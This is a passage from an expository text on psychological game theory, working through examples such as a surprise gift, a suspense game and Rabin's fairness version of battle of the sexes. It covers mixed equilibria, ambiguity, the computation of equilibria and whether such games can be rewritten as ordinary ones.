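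In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass defend the jumps by arguing that people think about expectations in a few coarse categories, such as "expects it" and "does not expect it", and that a good model should use such categories too. In one of their examples, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. But neither wants to confirm the other's low expectations. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, she gets −1 from defecting whatever he does, and the same is true for Bob if Alice is certain that he will defect.

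This game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Suppose Alice cooperates with positive probability. In equilibrium Bob would know this, so he would not be certain that she would defect. The usual payoffs would then apply, and she would do better by always defecting. But if she always defects, Bob is certain of it, and defecting is worth −1 to her, while cooperating is worth at least 0. Her utility jumps at the point where Bob becomes certain.

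Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass suggest that the problem may be Nash equilibrium rather than the game. An equilibrium requires Bob to know Alice's strategy, which doesn't suit a player who wants to surprise him. They also consider a weaker concept, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on. Every strategy in their prisoner's dilemma is rationalizable. Alice may cooperate, for instance, because she wrongly thinks that Bob is certain she will defect. Rationalizability avoids the contradiction, but because it permits every strategy in this game, it can't be used to predict what the players will do.

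Even this weaker concept fails for some games. Suppose Bob wants to propose marriage only if Alice does not suspect it at all, does not suspect that he thinks she might suspect it, and so on without end. Suppose also that both are rational, that each is sure the other is rational, that each is sure the other is sure of this, and so on.

- If Alice had no suspicion at any level, she would be certain that Bob was not going to propose. But a rational Bob holds back only if he thinks she might suspect at some level. She would know that too, and so would have a suspicion one level higher.
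- If Alice does have a suspicion at some level, one of them must think it possible that a rational Bob will propose. But he proposes only if he thinks she might have no suspicion at all, and the first case has just excluded that.

Bob therefore has no rationalizable strategy. He would have one if his wish covered any finite number of levels instead of infinitely many.

### Small mistakes and vague beliefs

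Many psychological games have several equilibria, so it is natural to look for a criterion, called a refinement, for discarding some of them. The best known is trembling-hand perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced for ordinary games in 1975. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each strategy is still a best reply when the other players make certain very rare mistakes. Proper equilibrium is a stricter version, in which mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are much rarer than those that reduce it less.

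The 1989 paper included a trembling-hand test for psychological games, in which players make small mistakes in their strategies but their beliefs stay fixed at the ones that match the original equilibrium. *Equilibrium refinement in psychological games* (Kolpin, 1992) took a different approach to perfect and proper equilibria, in which players choose beliefs as well as actions.

De Marco and colleagues model players whose beliefs are imprecise, which economists call ambiguity. Each player has a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one, and judges each strategy by its lowest expected utility across that set. In the paper's examples, the set contains every probability within a small distance ε of the correct one. The effect on the equilibria varies from game to game.

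In one example, Anne chooses between two actions, c and n. Action n is always worth 1 to her, and c is worth the probability John gave to her choosing c. (John also makes a choice, but it doesn't affect Anne.) Without ambiguity there are two equilibria. If John is certain she will choose n, c is worth 0 and she chooses n. If he is certain she will choose c, both actions are worth 1, so she is willing to choose c. With ambiguity of ε = 0.01, Anne allows that John's probability might be as low as 0.99 even if he is certain of c, so she values c at 0.99 and chooses n. The second equilibrium disappears for any ε above 0.

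The 1989 trembling-hand test would not remove that equilibrium, because with John's belief fixed at certainty, c is worth exactly 1 however John's hand trembles. The result therefore depends on whether we disturb the strategies or the beliefs. It also depends on the worst-case rule, because an optimistic Anne, who judged c by the highest probability John might assign to it, would still think c as good as n when he was certain of c.

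In another example, Anne decides whether to accept John's invitation to dinner. Accepting is worth 3 + p to her and declining is worth 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that John gives to her accepting. Without ambiguity, the only equilibrium is p = 1/2. With ambiguity, her worst case is always the lowest p in her set, because both values rise with p, so she acts as if p were ε lower than it is. The equilibrium moves to 1/2 + ε, or 0.55 if ε is 0.05.

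If accepting is instead worth 2 + 2p and declining 3 − p, there are three equilibria, at p = 0, 1/3 and 1, and a small amount of ambiguity leaves all of them in place. But it changes Anne's reason for mixing in the middle one. If she accepts with probability 1/3, her expected utility is

(1/3)(2 + 2p) + (2/3)(3 − p) = 8/3

for every p, so the mixture protects her completely against being wrong about John. With ambiguity, its worst case is better than that of accepting or declining for certain, so the mixture is her only best reply. This can't happen to a player who maximises expected utility in an ordinary game.

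De Marco and colleagues also prove that if the ambiguity shrinks to nothing in a suitable way, and the equilibria of the ambiguous games approach some combination of strategies, then that combination is an equilibrium of the game without ambiguity. So although a very small amount of ambiguity can eliminate an equilibrium, as it did with c, it cannot create one far from all the original ones.

### Computing equilibria

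Kwiatkowska and colleagues have written software that finds psychological Nash equilibria. It extends PRISM-games, a program for checking the behaviour of systems of interacting agents. They have used it on games about fairness and on traffic encounters, such as one between a driver and a pedestrian who wants to cross.

The program first picks a set of actions for each player to use with positive probability. It then looks for probabilities that make all the actions in a player's set equally good and no action outside the set better. In an ordinary game with two players, this means solving linear equations and inequalities. In a psychological game, the utilities also depend on these probabilities, as beliefs, so the equations are generally nonlinear and harder to solve.

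The program repeats this for every possible choice of sets. A player with m actions has 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets, so Tipper, with eleven possible tips, has 2,047. For two players with ten actions each, there are more than a million combinations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues accept that the method is efficient only for small games. For games with several stages, they also require each player's utility at a stage to depend only on beliefs about the actions at that stage.

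When a game has several equilibria, the program reports the one with the highest total utility and breaks ties in favour of player 1, then player 2 and so on. In the confidence game, total utility is 1 whether player 2 always accepts or always rejects. The program should therefore report the equilibrium in which player 2 always rejects, because player 1 gets 0 there and −1 in the other. Nothing in the players' motives favours that equilibrium, and numbering the players differently could change which one the program reports.

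## Why can an indifferent player not be assumed to choose a pure strategy?

In a psychological game, it can be a mistake to assume that a player who is indifferent between two actions simply takes one of them. Other people have beliefs about how the player will break the tie, and utility can depend on those beliefs. Mixing can therefore be necessary even if only one person has a choice to make, and not just in games like matching pennies, where two people are trying to outguess each other.

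### What ordinary games guarantee

Some ordinary games with several active players have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but a finite ordinary game with only one active player always has one. Each of the player's actions has a fixed expected utility, and because there are finitely many actions, at least one has the highest. The player can't do better than to take that action, and nobody else has a choice to make. In equilibrium, the others' beliefs about the action have to be correct, but they don't affect its utility.

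Mixed equilibria add little to the analysis of such a game. If a mixture of two actions is an equilibrium, both actions must have the highest available utility. Each action on its own is then also an equilibrium, as is every other mixture of the two, and the active player gets the same utility in all of them.

Psychological games lack both this guarantee and a related one. A finite ordinary game in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move always has a pure equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give an example of a psychological game of this kind that has no pure equilibrium. It has two players, one of whom wants to return kindness for kindness.

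### A gift that has to be a surprise

In their 1989 paper *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti described a game in which one player chooses whether to give another flowers or chocolates. The recipient makes no choice and would be happy with either. The giver wants whatever she gives to be a surprise.

Let q be the probability that the recipient assigns to receiving flowers. A simple model of the giver's wish makes flowers worth 1 − q to her and chocolates worth q, so each gift is worth the probability that the recipient assigns to the other.

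| Recipient's q | Flowers are worth | Chocolates are worth | Giver's best choice | q that would match this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Flowers | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Flowers | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, or any mixture | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Chocolates | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Chocolates | 0 |

The giver will not make either pure choice if the recipient expects it. If he is certain of flowers, flowers are worth nothing and chocolates are worth 1, so she switches to chocolates. Likewise, she switches to flowers if he is certain of chocolates.

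No belief above or below 1/2 can match the giver's best choice, as in the earlier gift example, where flowers lost all their value once q passed 1/2. But here she is indifferent at q = 1/2, so the only equilibrium is an even mixture, which gives her a utility of 1/2.

At q = 1/2 the giver is indifferent, but only because the recipient cannot tell which gift she will choose. Suppose we break the tie by assuming that she chooses flowers. In equilibrium the recipient knows this, so he is certain he will get flowers, and flowers are then worth 0 to her.

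The giver is like player 2 in matching pennies, who wants the coins to differ. But player 1 in that game also chooses a coin, and wants the coins to match. The recipient of the gift chooses nothing and need not care whether he guesses right. His belief agrees with the giver's strategy only because an equilibrium requires correct beliefs.

This also changes how the equilibrium responds to a player's tastes. Suppose a surprise with flowers is twice as good as a surprise with chocolates, so that flowers are worth 2(1 − q) and chocolates are still worth q. The two are equal at q = 2/3, so in equilibrium the giver is twice as likely to choose flowers as chocolates. The change in her tastes changes her own probability, whereas in the example of the burglars and the house owners, a heavier penalty for thieves changed how many owners switched on their alarms but not the share of burglaries.

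In *Gift giving with emotions* (1999), Ruffle studied a richer model in which players feel surprise, disappointment, embarrassment or pride when they compare the gift with what they believed beforehand. Depending on those beliefs and on what the gift costs, there may be an equilibrium with a gift, an equilibrium without one, or only a mixed equilibrium. Mixing can therefore be necessary even when the giver has motives besides surprise, which is the only motive in the flowers-and-chocolates game.

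### Three equilibria for one active player

A psychological game with one active player can also have pure equilibria and a separate mixed one. Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt an example, the bravery game, from the 1989 paper. Bob acts either boldly or timidly, and Ann only forms a belief about what he will do. Acting boldly is dangerous, but Bob thinks it worthwhile if Ann expects it of him. If α is the probability Ann assigns to his acting boldly, his payoff is 2 − α from acting boldly and 3(1 − α) from acting timidly.

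Bold is better when α is above 1/2 and timid is better when α is below it. There are three equilibria:

- Ann is certain that Bob will be timid, and he is. His utility is 3.
- Ann is certain that Bob will be bold, and he is. His utility is 1.
- Ann thinks the two equally likely, and Bob is indifferent. His utility is 1.5.

In an ordinary game, if Bob were indifferent in the mixed equilibrium, every other mixture would also be an equilibrium and give him the same utility. In this game, a mixture with a 60 percent chance of bold is not an equilibrium. If Ann expected it, bold would be worth 1.4 to Bob and timid 1.2, so he would always be bold.

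There is a reasonable case for ignoring the mixed equilibrium of the bravery game. If Ann thinks Bob is slightly more likely than not to act boldly, he does, which gives her reason to think boldness even more likely. A small shift in her belief away from one half therefore grows. In the gift game, such a shift shrinks, because a recipient who thinks flowers slightly more likely gets chocolates. But this argument is about how beliefs respond to experience, and it could not justify ignoring mixed equilibria in general.

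### An action that pure strategies never reach

The gift game has no pure equilibrium. Other games do have pure equilibria, but an analyst who looks only at those misses some of what the players might do. In a constructed example, a storyteller (player 1) chooses between two endings, L and R. A listener (player 2) chooses between staying to hear the story (In) and going home (Out), without knowing which ending the storyteller will use. The storyteller gets a utility of 0 whatever either player chooses.

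The listener enjoys suspense. If the listener assigns probability p to L, In is worth 4p(1 − p) and Out is worth 1/2. In is worth 0 when the listener is certain of either ending, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the listener thinks the two are equally likely.

If we allowed the storyteller only pure strategies, we would conclude that the listener never stays to hear the story. If the storyteller always uses L, then p = 1 in equilibrium, In is worth 0, and the listener goes home. If the storyteller always uses R, then p = 0, and the listener also goes home. Both are equilibria, and the listener gets 1/2 in each.

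With mixed strategies, the listener stays whenever

4p(1 − p) > 1/2

which is equivalent to p² − p + 1/8 < 0. The two solutions of p² − p + 1/8 = 0 are (1 − 1/√2)/2 and (1 + 1/√2)/2, or about 0.146 and 0.854. So the listener strictly prefers to stay at every belief between these two values.

This pattern cannot occur in an ordinary game. If In is worth 0 at both L and R, its expected utility is p · 0 + (1 − p) · 0 = 0 for every p, so Out is always better.

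Considering only pure strategies can miss an action in an ordinary game too, so this problem is not unique to psychological games. Suppose the storyteller is still indifferent, but the listener now bets on the ending and has three actions with ordinary utilities.

| Listener's action | Ending L | Ending R |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on L | 3 | 0 |
| Bet on R | 0 | 3 |
| Take a safe prize | 2 | 2 |

If the listener knows the ending, one of the bets is best. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the safe prize is best. So the listener chooses the safe prize in some equilibria where the storyteller mixes, but in none where the storyteller uses a pure strategy.

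Even so, no single alternative beats the safe prize at both endings, whereas Out beats In at both. In an ordinary game, if one action is worse than another against every pure strategy, it is also worse against every mixture, so it is never a best reply. In the suspense game, In is worse than Out against both pure strategies but better against most mixtures.

The listener's best possible utility also changes differently with p. With the bets, it is 3 when the ending is known and 2 at p = 1/2. In any ordinary game, each action's expected utility is a straight line in p. The highest of several straight lines cannot bulge upwards in the middle, so its greatest value is always at p = 0 or p = 1. Checking an indifferent player's pure strategies is therefore enough to find the best result for the other player. In the suspense game, however, the listener gets 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 1 in the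 middle.

This matters for software like that of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which looks for the equilibrium with the highest total utility. In an ordinary two-player game, such a program could save work by trying only the pure strategies of a player like the storyteller, who gets 0 whatever happens. In a psychological game, this shortcut can miss the best equilibrium, because expected utility need not be linear. In the suspense game, it would find a highest total utility of 1/2 instead of 1.

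### What sets the storyteller's probability?

The storyteller gets 0 from both endings, so every mixture of them is always a best reply. For any probability the storyteller gives to L, there is an equilibrium in which p equals that probability and the listener chooses the better action.

| Probability of L | In is worth | Listener's choice | Listener's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Out | 0.5 |
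| 0.1 | 0.36 | Out | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | In | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | In | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | In | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | Out | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Out | 0.5 |

There is an equilibrium for each probability of L between 0 and 1. Ordinary games with an indifferent player often have a continuum of equilibria too. If In were worth 0 at both endings, every probability of L would also be part of an equilibrium, but the listener would go home and get 1/2 in all of them. In the suspense game, the probability affects the listener's payoff even when it doesn't change the listener's choice. The listener stays at both 0.25 and 0.5, but enjoys the story more at 0.5.

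The storyteller's own incentives do not determine which of these probabilities to use. In the gift game, the giver's preference for surprise determines the probability, because any other would give her a reason to choose one gift for certain. In matching pennies, each player's probability has to keep the opponent indifferent. The storyteller is indifferent at all of these probabilities, and the listener does not need to be indifferent.

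Even a kind storyteller, whose utility equals the listener's enjoyment, would be indifferent between the endings. Such a storyteller would like the listener to think the endings equally likely, but p, like the taxi driver's expectation, is already fixed by the time the storyteller picks an ending. Every probability of L would therefore still be part of an equilibrium.

The storyteller could influence p by tossing a coin in front of the listener and promising to follow the result, but this would add a public announcement to the rules and make it a different game. A game form can also include a coin toss that no player controls, with an exogenous probability.

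### Don't people always do one definite thing?

A theory of people's behaviour may need mixed strategies even if each person always ends up doing one definite thing. For example, the giver comes back from the shop with either flowers or chocolates, and the storyteller tells one ending.

An indifferent giver still makes a definite choice, but it doesn't follow that the equilibrium of the gift game is pure. A pure equilibrium also requires the recipient to be certain in advance what the giver will choose, which the recipient may not be.

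In their 2009 framework, Battigalli and Dufwenberg exclude actual randomisation. Like Aumann and Brandenburger, they treat a mixed strategy as the other players' belief about what a player will do. In equilibrium, every action that the others think the player might take must then be a best reply.

Suppose the recipient thinks flowers and chocolates are equally likely, and the giver knows this. The giver buys chocolates because the chocolate shop is closer, though the walk is too short to affect her utility. Either gift is worth 1/2 to her, so both are best replies, and the recipient gave both positive probability. This meets every condition for the mixed equilibrium, although the giver did not randomize. Similarly, the storyteller may have settled on an ending weeks ago, and the listener's suspense depends only on not knowing which one.

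So equilibrium restricts the belief. In the gift game, it requires q to be 1/2 but allows the giver to choose either gift. The usual objection to mixed strategies, that people rarely randomise, has less force here than it might in matching pennies. A player in matching pennies might have to toss a coin to be unpredictable, but belief-dependent utility depends on the other person's uncertainty, whatever its source.

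The source of the uncertainty can also matter. Suppose a manager has one prize for two employees, and one of them is certain that the manager will toss a coin. An employee in a similar office is certain that their manager has a favourite, but has no idea who it is. Both give themselves a 50 percent chance of the prize, yet the second may feel much worse about losing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg observe that in a psychological game, a player who is certain that someone will randomise evenly can get a different utility from one who is evenly unsure which action that person will take. To capture the difference, one can add tossing a coin to the list of actions, so that it counts as a definite act, as the economist Alexander Sebald did in work on people's concern for fair procedures.

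### Why should the belief be the equilibrium one?

A recipient can be uncertain without holding the exact probabilities that the mixed equilibrium requires. He might think flowers 60 percent likely, or 20 percent, and the giver would still choose a single act. Distinguishing acts from beliefs explains what a mixed equilibrium means, but not why anyone's belief should match it.

One possible explanation relies on what the players know about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger proved their theorem about known conjectures for ordinary games, but similar reasoning works for the gift game. Suppose the recipient thinks flowers are 70 percent likely and the giver knows this. She will then choose chocolates. If the recipient knows that she is rational and that she knows his belief, he can predict her choice, so he can't still think flowers are 70 percent likely. Only q = 1/2 avoids this contradiction.

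This shows that no other belief could be known to both of them, given that he knows she is rational, but it doesn't explain how the recipient would arrive at one half. When q is 1/2, the giver has no reason to prefer either gift, so thinking about her motives can't tell him how likely each one is. If he remembers that the chocolate shop is closer, he may sensibly think chocolates 60 percent likely. As long as she doesn't know he believes this, his belief is sound and may well be more accurate than one half. This kind of reasoning doesn't help in the suspense game, because the storyteller is indifferent at every p.

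Symmetry cannot explain in general why a recipient would settle on the equilibrium value of q. It makes one half a natural choice when the two gifts are alike in every relevant way. But when flowers are worth 2(1 − q), the equilibrium is at q = 2/3, and it is hard to see why a recipient who knew nothing about game theory would settle on that number.

Nor would the giver choose it for him. Suppose she could commit herself publicly to giving flowers with probability f, so that the recipient's q became f. Her expected utility would be

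f · 2(1 − f) + (1 − f) · f = 3f(1 − f)

When he correctly anticipates f, her expected payoff is highest at f = 1/2, where it is 0.75, compared with 0.67 at the equilibrium probability of 2/3. Without a binding commitment she couldn't keep to an even mixture, because at q = 1/2 flowers would be worth 1 to her and chocolates only 1/2. The equilibrium probability is therefore the only one at which his belief and her incentives are consistent, and neither of them is aiming for it.

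Experience is a more promising explanation. Suppose there are many givers and recipients, and everyone sees what share of last year's gifts were flowers. Recipients take that share as their q, and each year a few givers switch to the gift that now does better. When flowers are worth 2(1 − q), they do better if their share is below 2/3 and worse if it is above, so the share moves towards 2/3. In the bravery game, the same process would move the population away from the mixed equilibrium until everyone was bold or everyone was timid. In the suspense game, the share of L endings would stay where it started, since storytellers have no reason to switch.

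The process works for gifts only if givers know what recipients expect. In an ordinary game, players may only need to learn how others act, and they can often see those actions afterwards. In a psychological game, players also have to learn what others believed. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that these beliefs typically can't be observed, and suggest studying a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which beliefs only have to be consistent with what the players observe.

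The gift game shows how much weaker this is. Suppose a woman is convinced that her husband always expects flowers, so she gives him chocolates every year. He soon expects chocolates but politely pretends to be surprised. She thinks each box has a utility of 1, but it is actually 0. He is right about what she will give him, and everything she sees is consistent with her belief about him, so she could keep giving him chocolates for decades even though the game has no pure equilibrium.

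## Can a psychological game be rewritten as an ordinary one?

Some psychological games cannot be rewritten as ordinary games by keeping the same players and actions and changing only the numbers in the payoff table. Many psychological games have the same equilibria as some larger ordinary game with extra actions or an extra player, though Battigalli and Dufwenberg wrote in 2020 that nobody had shown this for all the interesting ones. When some economists argue that psychological games are unnecessary because the right utilities would turn any of them into an ordinary game, they could mean either kind of rewriting.

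### Are new numbers enough?

Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) uses a game called battle of the sexes to show that changing the payoff numbers is not enough to rewrite a psychological game as an ordinary one. Two people each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both would rather be together than apart, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers the boxing. Their material payoffs are as follows, where the positive number X sets the size of the stakes.

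| | Player 2: Opera | Player 2: Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Opera** | 2X, X | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Boxing** | 0, 0 | X, 2X |

Rabin's players also like to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Whether player 2 is being unkind when she chooses boxing depends on what she expects player 1 to do. If she expects him at the boxing match, she is doing what is best for both of them, and he has nothing to repay. If she expects him at the opera, she is giving up X to deprive him of 2X, and he wants to hurt her in return.

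Let X be 0.6, and suppose player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose boxing. With Rabin's measure of kindness, player 1's utilities are:

| What player 1 thinks player 2 expects him to choose | Boxing is worth | Opera is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Opera | −0.4 | 0 |

Each row belongs to an equilibrium. In one, both players go to the boxing match. In the other, player 1 goes to the opera and player 2 to the boxing match, and each stays away from the other out of hostility. In the hostile case, boxing is worth X − 1 to player 1, so this equilibrium disappears if X is greater than 1.

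An ordinary payoff table has one number for player 1 when both players go to the boxing match, and one for when he goes to the opera and she goes to the boxing match. The first number must be larger than the second for the friendly equilibrium and smaller for the hostile one, so no single table can have both equilibria.

If the two numbers were equal, both outcomes could be equilibria of the table, but player 1 would be indifferent in each. An extra 0.1 for going to the boxing match would then make him go whenever player 2 was going. But Rabin's player 1 would refuse the extra 0.1 in the hostile equilibrium, because boxing would still be worth only −0.3 to him.

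The argument works because player 2 does the same thing in both equilibria. By contrast, in Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria when the stakes are small, and a new payoff table can reproduce them simply by making cooperation better against a cooperator and defection better against a defector. But a fixed degree of altruism would not produce such a table. With Rabin's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2X and raises the other's by 4X, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by only X and raises the other's by 5X. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also cooperate with a defector.

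The game of flowers and chocolates also shows that some psychological games can't be rewritten as ordinary ones. It has only one active player and no pure equilibrium, but every finite ordinary game with one active player has a pure equilibrium.

### Choosing what to believe

Rabin's argument rules out only rewriting the game by changing the utilities of existing actions. As Rabin notes, Kolpin argued that conventional game theory can handle psychological games if a player's strategy includes a choice of beliefs. Bob's expectation of Ann would then be one of his moves, and utility could depend on it just as it depends on his other moves.

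A conversion of this kind needs something to make players choose accurate beliefs. In the confidence game, suppose player 2 always accepts proposals, so that player 1's proposal has a 50 percent chance. If player 1 could choose any confidence q, his expected utility would be

0.5(1 + 2q) + 0.5(−8q) = 0.5 − 3q

He would choose q = 0, because low expectations soften a rejection. But in a psychological Nash equilibrium his belief has to be correct, so q is 0.5 and his utility is −1.

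Kolpin's approach lets researchers use the standard tools of game theory, including the refinements he set out to study. But it treats beliefs as something people choose, which is not how most people experience them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the paper pioneering and useful as a proof of concept, though they find its assumptions "too convoluted to be practical".

### Paying someone to report a belief

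Another way to convert a psychological game into an ordinary one is to have someone report a belief and reward accuracy. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe this method for games in which one person cares about another's opinion, as Eva cares about what Fred thinks of her talent. Suppose Fred, after watching Eva look for work, must report an estimate of her talent and earns more the closer he gets. Eva's utility can then depend on Fred's report instead of his belief. Since the report is an action, the result is an ordinary game of incomplete information.

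The reward has to make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule pays a person for a forecast according to what then happens. Suppose the recipient in the gift game reports a probability r of getting flowers. The quadratic scoring rule pays him 1 − (1 − r)² if he gets flowers and 1 − r² if he gets chocolates. If he really thinks the probability is q, his expected score is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

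Only the last term depends on the report. It is 0 if he reports q and negative otherwise, so he does best to tell the truth. Here are some possible reports when q is 0.7:

| Report | Score if flowers | Score if chocolates | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | **0.79** |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Many simpler rules fail this test. If the recipient got r for flowers and 1 − r for chocolates, his expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4r, so he would exaggerate and report 1.

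In the converted gift game, the giver gets 1 − r from flowers and r from chocolates, where r is the recipient's report. She chooses without seeing the report, and he reports without seeing the gift. His best report is the probability that she gives flowers, and she is willing to mix only if r is 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore the one from the original game, but the recipient is now an active player who tries to guess right, like the player in matching pennies who wants the coins to match.

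For this to work, the recipient must be able to report any number from 0 to 1. Allowing only the reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would leave finitely many pure strategies, as Nash's existence theorem requires, but it can change whether an equilibrium exists. The earlier example, where flowers lose all their value once q exceeds one half, has no equilibrium, but with rounded reports it has one. The giver chooses flowers with probability 0.55, which makes 0.5 and 0.6 equally good reports, and the recipient uses each half the time. Flowers are then worth 1 to her when he reports 0.5 and 0 when he reports 0.6, the same on average as chocolates.

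The person who reports must also have no other interest in the report. In the suspense game, the listener's utility from staying is 4p(1 − p), where p is the listener's own probability for one of the endings. Suppose we replaced p with the listener's report and added the quadratic score. A listener who stayed and was certain of that ending would get 0 for suspense and a score of 1 by telling the truth, for a total of 1. By reporting 0.6, the listener would get 0.96 for suspense and a score of 0.84, for a total of 1.8.

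We could avoid this by adding an outsider who reports the probability instead. In equilibrium the outsider and the listener both have correct beliefs, so the listener's suspense is the same as before. Outside equilibrium their beliefs can differ, so a listener who wrongly felt sure of the ending would still have the utility of someone in suspense if the outsider was unsure.

A similar limit applies even when the belief belongs to someone else. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that the two games are strategically equivalent only if the player who cares about the belief thinks the reporter is rational. If the giver suspects that the recipient fills in his forecast carelessly, she can no longer infer what he expects from his report.

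### Does it matter that the reporter is invented?

The main reason to convert a psychological game into an ordinary one is that mathematicians already know a lot about ordinary games. If the converted game is equivalent, any theorem about its equilibria also applies to the original. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept this and note that such transformations are common in pure and applied mathematics.

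They object to the further conclusion that nobody needs psychological games, because they think drawing it would "confuse formalism with reality". The rules of a real interaction are a matter of fact, and an experimenter can design and control them. If the recipient of a gift takes no action, a model in which he submits forecasts for a reward misdescribes the situation, even if it correctly predicts the gift.

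The invented reward can also distort the predicted behavior once we add another motive. Suppose the giver cares about the recipient's utility as well as about surprising him. In the original game, he is equally happy with either gift, so her concern for him changes nothing. In the converted game, he gets a higher score when he guesses the gift correctly. If she puts more weight on his utility than on surprise, she will give him whatever he guesses, and the game acquires two pure equilibria. An analyst could exclude the score from the utility she cares about, but that requires knowing which part of his payoff was invented.

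The objection therefore doesn't count against conversion as a method of proof, provided that one translates the result back. Converting an ordinary game into a psychological one is sometimes convenient too. An adviser may want to seem competent only because future clients will pay more, which is an ordinary motive in a long repeated game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention that economists sometimes replace such a game with a short psychological one, in which the adviser simply cares what people think.

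### Preferences over strategies

In *Tit for Tat*, Segal and Sobel (1999) take a different approach, which leaves beliefs out of the utility function and adds no players. They start from a player's preferences over his or her own strategies, given the opponent's strategy. These preferences need not agree with the player's selfish interests, but they must satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, so the player's utility is still linear in his or her own mixing probabilities.

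Segal and Sobel also assume that if two of player i's strategies give both players the same selfish expected utilities, player i is indifferent between them. Harsanyi had used a similar assumption about society, that it is indifferent between two policies if all its members are, to show that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. By the same reasoning, player i must choose as if to maximise

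uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ) + a(σⱼ) · uⱼ(σᵢ, σⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two players' selfish utilities. (They need a slightly stronger assumption to guarantee that a player's own selfish utility counts positively.) The weight a(σⱼ) can be different for each strategy of the opponent. It is positive if player i is willing to make a sacrifice to help player j, negative if player i is willing to make one to do harm, and always 0 in standard theory. Under further conditions, the weight is higher when player i considers the opponent's strategy nicer.

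This approach keeps Nash equilibrium and removes the infinite hierarchy of beliefs. An equilibrium exists if preferences are continuous and linear in the sense above. But the 1999 version cannot reproduce Rabin's example. When player 2 chooses boxing, boxing is worth X + 2aX to player 1 and the opera is worth 0. He prefers boxing if a is above −1/2 and the opera if a is below −1/2. Since a depends only on player 2's strategy, it has the same value in both equilibria.

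The published version, *Tit for tat* (Segal and Sobel, 2007), avoids this problem. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe its preferences as depending on the equilibrium probabilities of both players' actions. Player 1's weight could then be 0 when both are expected at the boxing match, and −1 when he is expected at the opera and she at the boxing. Segal and Sobel observe that this can be seen as a reformulation of the 1989 games in normal form. That seems right for equilibrium, where everybody's beliefs match the strategies. It is less useful for analysing a player who is wrong about what the opponent expects, because the model no longer includes beliefs.

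The weighted sum can represent a wish to help or harm the other player, but it also leaves out some motives, such as the wish to surprise them. In the gift game, each player's selfish utility is the same whichever gift is given, so under the weighted sum the giver would be indifferent between the gifts whatever the recipient expected.

### Games with intentions

Bjorndahl and colleagues stay closer to the original psychological game. Their Bayesian games with intentions distinguish intended actions from actual ones. Each type has its own intended action, so beliefs about types are also beliefs about intentions, and utility can depend on those beliefs.

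If we fix everybody's intentions, the game becomes an ordinary Bayesian game. A rule that assigns an action to every type is an equilibrium if every type does best by following it when we fix everybody's intentions to be the actions it assigns.

Their equivalence theorem concerns a game with intentions whose utilities agree with those of a given psychological game, once we work out the hierarchy of beliefs that belongs to each type. A strategy combination σ is a psychological Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule by which all types of each player i use σᵢ is an equilibrium of the game with intentions. The proof is short:

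1. If every type of player i intends σᵢ, nobody can be wrong about player i's strategy by being wrong about player i's type. It is therefore common knowledge that the players intend σ.
2. The hierarchy of beliefs for every type is then the one that matches σ, and utility no longer varies with the type.
3. The condition that no type wants to depart from σᵢ is then the same as the second condition for a psychological Nash equilibrium.

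The model can have very few types, because an equilibrium of this kind uses only the beliefs that match σ. This makes it simpler than a utility function defined on every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

Different types of a player can also choose different actions in equilibrium. In one of Bjorndahl and colleagues' examples, player 1 gets 1 for choosing an action that player 2 was certain would not occur, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 has two types, whom we can call Xavier and Xenia.

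| Player 1's type | Intends | Is certain that player 2 is certain of facing | So thinks player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | Left | Xenia | Right |
| Xenia | Right | Xavier | Left |

Each type is sure that its intended action will surprise player 2, so neither wants to change it. This is an equilibrium in pure strategies, and it depends on player 2 being certain of the wrong type. If player 2 always knows which type player 1 is, player 2 knows the intention, and the pure equilibrium no longer exists.

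This conversion produces an ordinary Bayesian game for each set of intentions rather than a single game for all of them, just as each candidate σ in the 1989 framework defines its own ordinary game. The equilibrium existence theorem for finite Bayesian games therefore does not carry over. Bjorndahl and colleagues give an example with two types for each player and no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Player 1 prefers left unless player 2 is certain of left, and then prefers right. As in the earlier examples without an equilibrium, utility jumps when a belief reaches a particular value.

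### Utility attached to descriptions

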